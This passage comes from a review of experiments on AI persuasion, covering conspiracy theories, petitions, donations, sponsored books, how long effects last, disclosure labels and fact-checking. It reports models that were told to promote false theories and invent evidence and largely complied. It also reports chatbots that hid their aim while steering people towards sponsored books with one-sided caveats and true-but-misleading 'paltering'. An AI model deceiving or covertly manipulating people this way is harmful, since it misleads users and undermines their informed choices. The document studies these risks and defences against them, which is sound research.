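When accuracy was required, the effect of promoting was about two thirds smaller, while debunking remained roughly as effective as before. The team recruited participants for each experiment separately, so they were not randomly assigned between the two instructions, and those in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. Within the third experiment, however, the team randomly assigned participants to hear one side or the other, and debunking was clearly more persuasive.

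Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o changed sides. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, it did not really argue for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI kept about 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points. A weighted average of the two nearly reproduces the overall result:

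0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points.

If the model had never changed sides, promoting would have raised belief by about 7.6 points instead of 11.9. On this estimate, weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of the lost persuasion, and changing sides explains the rest. Both effects favor true claims, but a company that wanted to mislead people could probably train its model not to change sides.

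The fourth experiment tested four leading models of the time on 1,272 people, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

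GPT-5.2 mostly did the opposite of what it was instructed to do. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so people told to expect nothing in particular ended up believing the theory less. The team had given all the models the same permission to lie, so this behaviour came from OpenAI's training. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of request, but the other three companies had not done so.

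Of the three models that complied with the request, the one that made the fewest false claims was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini's lower compliance probably reduced its average. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a model has to make more false claims to be more persuasive.

### Corrections and sharing

After the conversations in which the AI promoted a theory, every participant received a correction. They read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99% after the AI promoted the theory,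 and finished at 10%.

The conditions for the correction were almost ideal. It came within minutes, answered the exact claims the person had read, and followed a warning that the earlier AI had probably misled them. Outside a study, anyone correcting the claims would have to know about the conversation, have access to it and get the person's attention. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the rebuttals.

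In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking the theory reduced the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would probably share one opposing it by 22.2. Promoting the theory raised the proportion who would probably share a supportive post by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

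In conversations where the AI argued for its assigned side, debunking had about three times as much effect as promoting on what people were willing to post. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. That would also explain why debunking reduced people's willingness to share the theory even when it did not reduce their belief in it. However, none of the posts went online, so the experiment measured only intentions.

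### Is there still a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy?

Newer results show that a model can be both persuasive and accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies from the UK experiment. The study was mainly about disclosure labels, but it reused the earlier information instruction word for word and copied the fact-checking method. Among people who saw no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. Of the 12,681 claims the model made, 95.7% were accurate, compared with 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the same instruction. More than half of the remaining claims scored exactly 50, the highest score that did not count as accurate.

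GPT-5.6 Terra was far more accurate than the March 2025 GPT-4o, but it was under less pressure to produce facts. It made two claims per message, while GPT-4o under the information instruction made more than 25 per conversation, or roughly three or four per message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that GPT-5.6 Terra made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in the UK experiment, but the UK average covers all eight instructions, most of which led to few claims. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that newer models can supply more information without losing accuracy.

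Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used only one persuasive instruction, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra would be more accurate under a less persuasive one. The UK experiment found the trade-off by making that comparison. They therefore say that their result does not contradict the earlier finding.

Accuracy still depends heavily on the model. The 2026 expert study used versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The range was even wider in the conspiracy experiments, from 3.6% false claims to 88.6%, but those models were allowed to lie and most of the theories they had to defend were false.

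So the trade-off is not inevitable, and it may now be much weaker for a well-trained model with a reasonable case to argue. It can return when the model must defend a false conclusion and is allowed to invent evidence, or when training rewards only persuasion.

### True claims that mislead

An accuracy score measures whether each claim is true, not whether the whole argument is fair. Suppose ten towns introduced a 20-mile-an-hour limit, and casualties fell in eight and rose in two. An AI opposing the limit could describe only the two failures, with correct figures and real sources. Every claim would score 100, but the listener would get the wrong idea of what usually happens. Psychologists call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering".

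The truth-only experiment suggests that this works. When GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory under that instruction, only 5.9% of its supporting claims were false, yet in the conversations where it stuck to its task, it raised belief nearly two thirds as much as the standard model did. Costello and colleagues also found that in the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, close to the averages for all promoting conversations. They did not randomise accuracy within an experiment, and an AI may find more accurate material for theories that are easier to believe. But most of the persuasion evidently didn't depend on made-up claims.

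Averages also treat every claim as equally important. If an AI makes 19 true statements about how a policy works and one false statement about what it costs, it scores 95%, even if the false statement matters most. GPT-5.6 Terra's score of 95.7% therefore rules out widespread fabrication, but its arguments could still have been slanted. They probably were, because the model was instructed to win support for one side.

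People need different defences against invented evidence and selectively chosen evidence. Someone who looks up a fabricated trial will find that it never took place, but someone who looks up the two towns will find that the AI described them correctly, and will need to know about the other eight to see the problem. Researchers could measure deception by selection by showing independent experts the whole conversation and asking what important evidence the AI had left out, but none of these studies did that.

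## Do the same tactics make people act, and do the effects last?

A campaign for a 20-mile-an-hour limit needs people to sign petitions and vote, and to still support the limit when the council decides. Most researchers who study AI persuasion only ask for people's opinions a few minutes after the conversation, so they don't measure whether people act or stay persuaded.

### Signing a real petition

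*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action directly. In two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, 14,779 UK adults talked with an LLM, most of them about real petitions from organisations such as Save the Children, the Woodland Trust and the civil liberties group Liberty. The LLM had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted about five turns and seven minutes. A control group talked with the LLM about a neutral subject such as recycling and then had the same chance to sign.

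Participants who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and click a button. The team counted only those who completed every step.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
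| Gave charity money to the petition's organisation, not an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of their own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | – |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click | +2.3 clicks | – |

The last result is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when the team left out the petition on child poverty. The evidence for an effect on signing is much stronger. In the second experiment, about 20 more people in every 100 signed than in the control group. The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points doesn't show that LLMs had become more persuasive, since the strategies and some of the petitions changed along with the models.

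The team also reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the effects in its own study matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the team paid participants to talk to the AI, whereas a campaign would first have to get people to start a conversation.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

The second experiment compared eight strategies:

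- **Emotion:** use vivid images and a sense of injustice
- **Planning:** get the person to settle when, where and how they will act
- **Identity:** describe the person as someone who acts on their values
- **Commitment:** move from small agreements to an explicit pledge
- **Regret:** have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing
- **Facts about the issue:** use the information instruction from the 2025 opinion experiment
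- **Facts about impact:** show how one person's action leads to measurable results
- **Combined:** choose freely among all of these

The combined strategy raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, the planning strategy by 21.2 and the commitment strategy by 20.6. Giving facts about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, an LLM that stuck to facts changed opinions more than one that was free to choose its strategy.

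The strategies differed only slightly in their effect on signing. The weakest had more than two thirds of the effect of the strongest, whereas the effects on support for the petitions ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all the variation in signing (p = 0.002). But with about 1,000 people per strategy, the margin of error on the difference between any two is up to about four percentage points, so the order in the middle of the ranking is unreliable.

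The case against facts is also weaker in the first experiment. Facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other persuasive instructions. They raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the mix, so the LLM was only slightly less effective at winning signatures when it used facts about the issue.

Effects on opinion and signing were unrelated across conditions, with a correlation of 0.05 among the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 among the eight strategies in the second. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with opinion change (0.87 and 0.85) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

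These correlations show that ranking strategies by opinion change is a poor way to predict which will produce the most signatures. A person's opinion may still affect whether they sign. When every strategy produces a similar number of signatures, there is little variation to predict, and a few points of chance error can hide a moderate relationship.

A further analysis suggests why the effects on opinions and signatures differed. The LLMs changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who already wants the speed limit doesn't need another casualty figure to be convinced, but a nudge to sign now may be enough. Political scientists call this mobilisation, as distinct from persuasion. The team checked whether supporters' opinions had stayed the same only because they were already near the top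 of the scale, but that did not explain the pattern.

An experiment before the 2024 US presidential election found a similar division. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking with an AI that supported him, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with one that supported her. An AI that supported the voter's own candidate barely changed their preference, but Lin and colleagues report that it raised how likely people said they were to vote, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters.

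Facts could still affect what people said they would do. When Lin and colleagues barred the AI from using facts in Canada, intended votes for Poilievre rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.2, though the ban had no clear effect for Carney. Choosing a candidate may depend more on opinion than signing a petition does, because the AI has to win over people who prefer someone else. However, people stated these intentions in a survey and may not have acted on them.

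### Facts about what a donation achieves

In the last experiment of their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people talked with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 with an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

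Claude's only strategy was to give facts about impact. It was instructed to share concrete information about how individual donations produce measurable results, such as what a small gift pays for.

| Persuader | Extra donation per person, compared with the control group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

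Claude did better than the canvassers because the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher, and those who donated gave about 13p more.

Facts about an action may help move people to take it, as well as change their minds. Facts about child poverty explain why the problem matters, which a sympathetic person already accepts. That person may still doubt that giving is worth the trouble, and facts about what 50p would do address that doubt.

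The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because no group talked with a version of Claude that used another strategy. Claude may have beaten the canvassers for the same reasons that AI beat humans at changing opinions, including its speed. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive tactics in a questionnaire. Its lead was 10.3 points for facts about impact, but 15.0 for helping people plan and 12.6 for building commitment. Either Claude did more than its instructions asked, or people who felt convinced gave it high marks for everything. The stakes were also low, since people were giving away part of a pound they had just received.

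### Steering people towards a product

Shopping is another test of behaviour, and the AI relied less on evidence there. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

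Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked with one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table also gives the average detection score. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
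|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, without labels, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book did not reliably change when a chatbot replaced the search page, but it more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade. The five models were about equally persuasive. With labels, the share fell by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, partly because it used fewer of the tactics that might have revealed that intent.

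Salvi and colleagues then compared how the models described sponsored and other books in the same conversation. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and linked them to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. For the other books, the models were 55 points more likely to add caveats and 42 points more likely to give a perfunctory description. They rarely made things up, and did so only 3 points more often for sponsored books.

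In a mediation analysis, caveats about the alternatives had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions and personalisation. Superlatives had no detectable association, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained them. The models chose these tactics during the conversation, so a reader who already liked a sponsored book may have prompted the model to promote it more warmly.

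Personalisation may matter more in book recommendations than in politics because whether a novel suits someone depends on their taste, while the best argument for a policy may be the same for most people. Giving caveats only about the books that aren't sponsored can amount to paltering (misleading people with true statements), even though each caveat may be fair.

After choosing a book, participants could swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbot had created real conviction. A simpler reading is that few people cared much which book they got, since most people in every group chose $1 over a book that cost $7.40 on average. When the team revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with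 a persuasive chatbot.

People with so little at stake have little reason to examine a recommendation. The team had also asked participants not to look the books up online, which removed the easiest way of checking. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how far a chatbot could steer someone buying a car or choosing a pension.

### How much is left months later

In the 2025 UK experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. A commentary on the US election experiment, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, gives a similar figure for candidate preference over the same period. The expert study had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, and participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 to keep or give away.

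| Experiment | Outcome | Time since conversation | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK opinion experiment | Opinions on policies | 1 month | 36% of the effect in the first set of conversations, 42% in the second |
| US election experiment | Candidate preference | 1 month | About a third |
| 2024 conspiracy experiments | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Most of the effect, with little fading |
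| Expert study, AI | Opinions on policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Expert study, human persuaders | Opinions on policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% (from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero) |
| Expert study, donations | A new donation | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect of AI or canvassers |

On policies and candidates, then, most of the effect disappeared within a month, though the fading seems to slow down after that. Suppose it continued at a constant rate, with 40% of the effect surviving each month. After five months the share left would be

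0.4⁵ ≈ 1%,

which would turn 12.9 points into about 0.1. The expert study found 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and most of those people had waited ten months. Much of the change apparently wears off quickly, while a small part persists. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such persistence is hard to explain if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

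Persuasive effects also often fade in studies without AI. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes one experiment in which framing a bill a certain way raised support for it by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, of which 0.41 points remained ten days later. In another experiment, news coverage made people more cynical about politics, but the effect had almost disappeared after a week.

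A persuader could repeat the message. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study of 2,588 people who received either one message about climate change or three. Repetition made the effect last longer, but only in the short term. It is unknown whether repeated conversations with an AI would do better.

For some purposes, the effect doesn't need to last. A petition signature still counts after the signer loses enthusiasm, and Save the Children keeps the first donation even if the donor gives nothing extra four months later. An AI that shifts opinion for a week could therefore matter a great deal just before a vote, but much less in a debate that runs for years.

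### Does change based on evidence last longer?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that persuasion by evidence should last if people think the evidence through. The conspiracy experiments seem to support this, because the AI relied heavily on evidence and its effect hardly faded. But the AI in the expert study also had instructions to argue with facts, and its effect shrank by 86%.

The topic may explain the difference in how long the effects last better than the tactic does. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a faked moon landing is wrong can answer it the next time it comes up, while someone persuaded to support a speed limit will keep hearing reasonable arguments against it. The longer wait before the follow-up in the expert study also explains some of the difference, but not why the effects on policy views faded quickly within a month.

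Change can also last when people aren't given many facts. In the video experiment by Santoro and colleagues, a canvasser's story still had effects after five weeks, and Kalla and Broockman found effects of deep canvassing months later.

In their follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that opinion changes produced by the AI's long, rapid messages faded faster than those produced by human persuaders, but the comparison is too imprecise for a firm conclusion. Ignoring uncertainty in the immediate effects, between 3% and 26% of the AI's effect remained, compared with between 0% and 26% of the human persuaders' effect.

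Apparently no published study has randomly assigned people to conversations with or without evidence and compared how much of each effect lasts. The 2025 UK experiment came close, because it randomised the strategies and included a follow-up. But the durability results that Hackenburg and colleagues published compare conversations with single messages, not one strategy with another. The US election experiment also included a follow-up, but it had no version without facts.

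Such a test would probably need tens of thousands of returning participants. If 40% of each effect in the UK experiment lasted a month, 4.2 points would remain from the information instruction and 3.3 from the plain one. Researchers would have to detect whether the actual gap was larger or smaller than this 0.9-point difference, which is what equal fading predicts.

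## What changes when people know the aim or can check the claims?

In most of the experiments so far, the AI concealed its aim, and participants had little reason to look up what it told them. Someone making a real decision may know whose interests a chatbot serves, and can usually check its claims. Knowing the aim gives people a reason to doubt the whole argument, and checking the claims can show them which parts are wrong.

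### Labelling the AI and disclosing its aim

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this knowledge makes people harder to persuade. Their 1,500 British participants all discussed a policy with GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the information instruction from the UK experiment and orders to hide its aim. Chance decided what participants saw:

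- One group saw an ordinary chat window with no label.
- Another saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content, which stated that their conversation partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this during the conversation.
- The last group saw the same card with the chatbot's aim added. The card named the position the chatbot had to win support for, disclosed its instruction to hide this, and quoted part of its instructions word for word.

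| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it, because no group had a neutral conversation for comparison. The comparison between groups is still sound, because the server running the chatbot received no information about what each participant had seen.

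The AI label made no difference. After adjustment for starting opinions, the gap was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1, which is narrow enough to rule out any sizeable effect. The label probably had no effect because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Of those who saw no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, and about 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

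Disclosing the aim reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.2), or about half. The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. Only 79% of the people told the aim remembered the disclosure, and among those who did, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points.

People who knew the aim argued back more. They rated their own counterarguing about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than the group with only the AI label. In the chat, 15.5% of them wrote an open objection such as "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. They also felt more manipulated and rated the chatbot as colder, but they were not detectably angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer. The persuasion knowledge model predicts this kind of response. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomised only the disclosure, so they can't show that arguing back protected people.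 Some of the difference may also come from people not wanting to admit that a chatbot changed their opinion when they had just read that this was its aim.

About half of the effect remained, even though people could read exactly what the chatbot was for. There is no sign that the disclosure made them better at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. More than 95% of the claims this group heard were accurate, so they were mostly discounting true information. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it. Disclosure would presumably hurt an honest campaign with a good case in the same way.

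The card might protect people more outside a study, because an ordinary voter could close the window, while participants had to stay for two exchanges. But it might protect them less if they stop noticing a warning they see every day. A disclosure also relies on information from the chatbot's operator, so a campaign that wants to deceive people could give a false aim.

### Why did disclosure matter less for conspiracy theories?

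Disclosing the aim did not detectably weaken the AI in the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues. Disclosure removed roughly 16% of the AI's full effect there (interval from a 23% gain to a 56% loss), compared with roughly 54% in the policy experiment (interval 35% to 73%). The two results conflict less than the estimates suggest, because a true loss of 40% would fit both. The conspiracy experiment was also much smaller, with 132 people who knew the aim compared with 497 in the policy experiment.

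If the difference is real, the most plausible explanation is that the aim was already obvious to people discussing a conspiracy theory, since an AI that rebuts someone's theory reveals its aim in its first message. A chatbot that offers facts about an unfamiliar policy can pass for a neutral source, so disclosing its aim tells people more.

The effect of knowing the speaker's aim may also depend on the subject. If someone who thinks the moon landing was faked learns that a horizontal rod held up the Apollo flag, the rod explains why the flag stood out, regardless of who mentions it or why. But the strength of a list of a policy's benefits depends partly on what the speaker left out, and knowing that the speaker wants to win support is a good reason to suspect that something is missing.

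The policy experiment also disclosed more, telling participants that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim, which might have offended them more than the aim itself. But their average rating of how deceived they felt rose only from about 1.7 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale, so feeling betrayed probably wasn't the main cause. The chatbot also had a campaign behind it, whereas the conspiracy AI belonged to researchers with no obvious stake in the matter. The campaign was behind the chatbot in all three groups, so it can't explain the result by itself, but it may have given people a reason to take the disclosed aim seriously.

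Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The book-shopping experiment suggests that disclosure does not always halve an effect, since a notice and "Sponsored" labels did not reliably stop people from choosing the books the chatbot was promoting. Those shoppers may not have cared that someone was steering them.

Another approach is to teach people how LLMs work before they talk to a persuasive one. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 American participants. About half played the part of an LLM in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between replies to earn a reward, and the examples included persuasive and manipulative messages. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, make a payment for no particular cause, or book a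 featured hotel.

The tutorial lowered the odds that the chatbot would succeed by 42% (interval 4% to 65%). If the chatbot would otherwise have persuaded half of the people, this reduction would bring that down to about 37%. The evidence is weak because the result only just reached significance (p = 0.045). The chatbot's success rate fell in all three situations, including the request for a genuine charity, so the tutorial may have made people warier in general.

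### An adviser that is always wrong

People might also learn to distrust an AI from experience. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with questions that have known answers. One concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, and asked on which day it would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, though an AI arguing for the wrong answer had to defend day 5.) The procedure went like this:

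1. Participants answered 30 questions, choosing between two options each time, and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an adviser. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
3. They discussed a fifth question, on which the adviser always argued against their answer. The outcome was how often they switched to the adviser's answer.

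Only some participants learned the right answer after each conversation. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The adviser was allowed to make false claims. The instructions included a warning that it might not always be correct, but didn't identify it as an LLM. The table shows how often the LLM persuaded participants on the fifth question.

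| Experiment | Fifth question | Learned the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
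| 4 (140 adults) | One they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people followed a reliable adviser much more often than an unreliable one. Without it, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The third experiment is the best evidence, because chance decided who received feedback. Its participants were 95% confident on average in their answer to the fifth question, and they were right. Yet an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked 48% of them out of it if they had received no feedback. (The gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.)

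The percentages for unsure participants are less striking than they look, because Jones and colleagues estimated that people in the first experiment would have switched about 40% of the time by chance alone. Their estimate for the third experiment was about 3%.

Most of the persuasion came from the argument. In another part of the third experiment, the adviser only displayed an answer, without giving reasons. When this adviser had always been wrong and people got no feedback, it persuaded 16% of them, a third of the share persuaded by the conversation. So people were not just deferring to whatever an AI told them.

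Participants noticed some of the errors. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the adviser had a track record, it won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Across all the experiments, being right gave the adviser an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point among people who were 50% confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, though, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

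Resisting one false argument didn't make people more cautious about the next. In the second experiment, they correctly judged that the reliable adviser had made fewer mistakes than the other two, but they followed all three equally. Perhaps they trusted their own judgement enough to keep their answer but not enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, the LLM won 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. That left little room for a good record to raise trust, so experience mainly gave people a chance to lose it. People who lost trust still could not tell whether the adviser was mistaken or dishonest. In the first experiment, they rated error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations for the adviser that was always wrong (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), so feedback can expose false answers without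 revealing the adviser's aim.

These participants earned nothing for being right and had agreed not to look anything up, so people with more at stake might do better. But feedback is rarely as quick or clear as it was here. A minister won't learn the right answer five minutes after a conversation about a speed limit. If the council adopts the limit, it will take years to learn whether it affected casualties, which may also change for other reasons.

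### What people do when they can look things up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people check a chatbot's answers. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice factual questions. The chatbot displayed its own answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search the web, or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

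Of the participants, 87% used at least one of these tools, but that includes people who only asked the same chatbot more questions. About 28% never opened another source. After adjustment, the odds of a correct final answer were still about eight times as high when the chatbot had been right as when it had been wrong.

Whether people checked depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened them for none. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask their questions of the chatbot that had given them the answer.

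Opening more web pages wasn't associated with greater accuracy, partly because the questions were hard to check. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and when the chatbot was wrong, it gave the most common misleading answer from search results. One question asked which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia article ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot could easily become more confident in a wrong answer.

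People who tended to consult other AI systems were more accurate. But when a person consulted more of them than usual on a question, their answer was no more accurate. So people who use several AIs may simply be better at this sort of task.

The experiment also varied the chatbot's tone, giving some participants a warm version with emojis and friendly remarks. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high, which is better evidence than the earlier experiments offered that warmth makes people more likely to accept errors. But warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much (an estimate that narrowly missed significance) and had no detectable effect on accuracy, so it may just make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot says.

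Other experiments suggest that searching is of limited help. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered medical questions with an AI and could also use other sources. Searching the web made them less likely to agree blindly with the AI and improved their accuracy, but they still did worse overall than people who had no AI. In a set of five experiments on false news, searching online raised the probability that people would rate a false or misleading article as true by 18% to 22%.

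A second AI can help people check claims while they are using it, but it may not teach them to check claims alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real. Discussing an item with an AI that could search the web improved their accuracy by 21%. But on new items that they judged alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. The AI looked unusually good because the team had removed the items it got wrong in advance. All the participants used the AI, so the study can't show whether their unaided accuracy would have declined without it.

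### How much would a few spot checks catch?

A busy official who receives a long argument from an AI will check a few claims at most. Suppose they pick the claims at random, every check gives the right verdict, and each claim has the same chance of being false, independently of the others. If *f* is the share of false claims and *n* is the number of checks, the chance of catching at least one falsehood is

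1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

We can use two values for *f*. The first, 30%, is roughly the rate in the most persuasive set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025. The second, 5%, is close to the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Share of false claims | Chance of catching one with 3 checks | With 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 97% | 7 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 45 |
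| 0%, but selected to favour one side | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Three checks are therefore a reasonable defence against an AI that often invents claims, but a poor one against an AI that rarely does. Real checks also miss some false claims. If each check detected a false claim only 60% of the time, the chance of catching at least one with three checks would fall from 66% to 45% at the higher rate of invention, and from 14% to 9% at the lower rate.

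Checking claims at random is also inefficient. If the case for a speed limit depends on the results of one trial, the official should look up that trial rather than the price of the signs. That single check could be enough, but only if the official can tell which claim the argument depends on and remembers to check claims they would like to be true.

Catching an AI in one falsehood can also make people trust its other claims less. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned that an adviser had been wrong followed it less afterwards. An AI therefore risks its credibility each time it invents evidence for someone who checks, though the risk is much smaller with a voter who never looks anything up.

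### When every claim is true

Checking claims one by one can't show whether an AI has picked its facts selectively. If it accurately describes two towns where casualties rose after a new speed limit and leaves out eight where they fell, both descriptions will pass. Checking might even do harm, because an official who has confirmed three claims in a row may feel justified in believing the conclusion.

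In that situation, the official needs somebody with a reason to mention the other eight towns, such as an opponent of the campaign, an independent adviser or a second AI instructed to argue the other side. Jones and colleagues point to an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which true answers gained a larger advantage when two AIs debated each other than when one advised alone. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the first AI's false claims more than undid the first conversation's effect, but it corrected invented claims rather than omissions.

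How someone uses a second AI therefore matters. If the official asks it to verify each claim, it will confirm the claims about both towns. If they ask for the best evidence against the conclusion, or for the results from every town that tried the limit, it should find the other eight. The second AI may be selective too, but it is unlikely to leave out the same evidence.

Knowing the aim helps because it gives people a reason to ask what is missing before they have found anything wrong, but it doesn't tell them what the missing evidence is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to come up with objections on their own during the chat, and the chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points. No participant received both the chatbot's aim and an opposing case, so it is unknown how much of the remaining effect a good opponent would have removed.

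## Do knowledge and careful thinking protect people?

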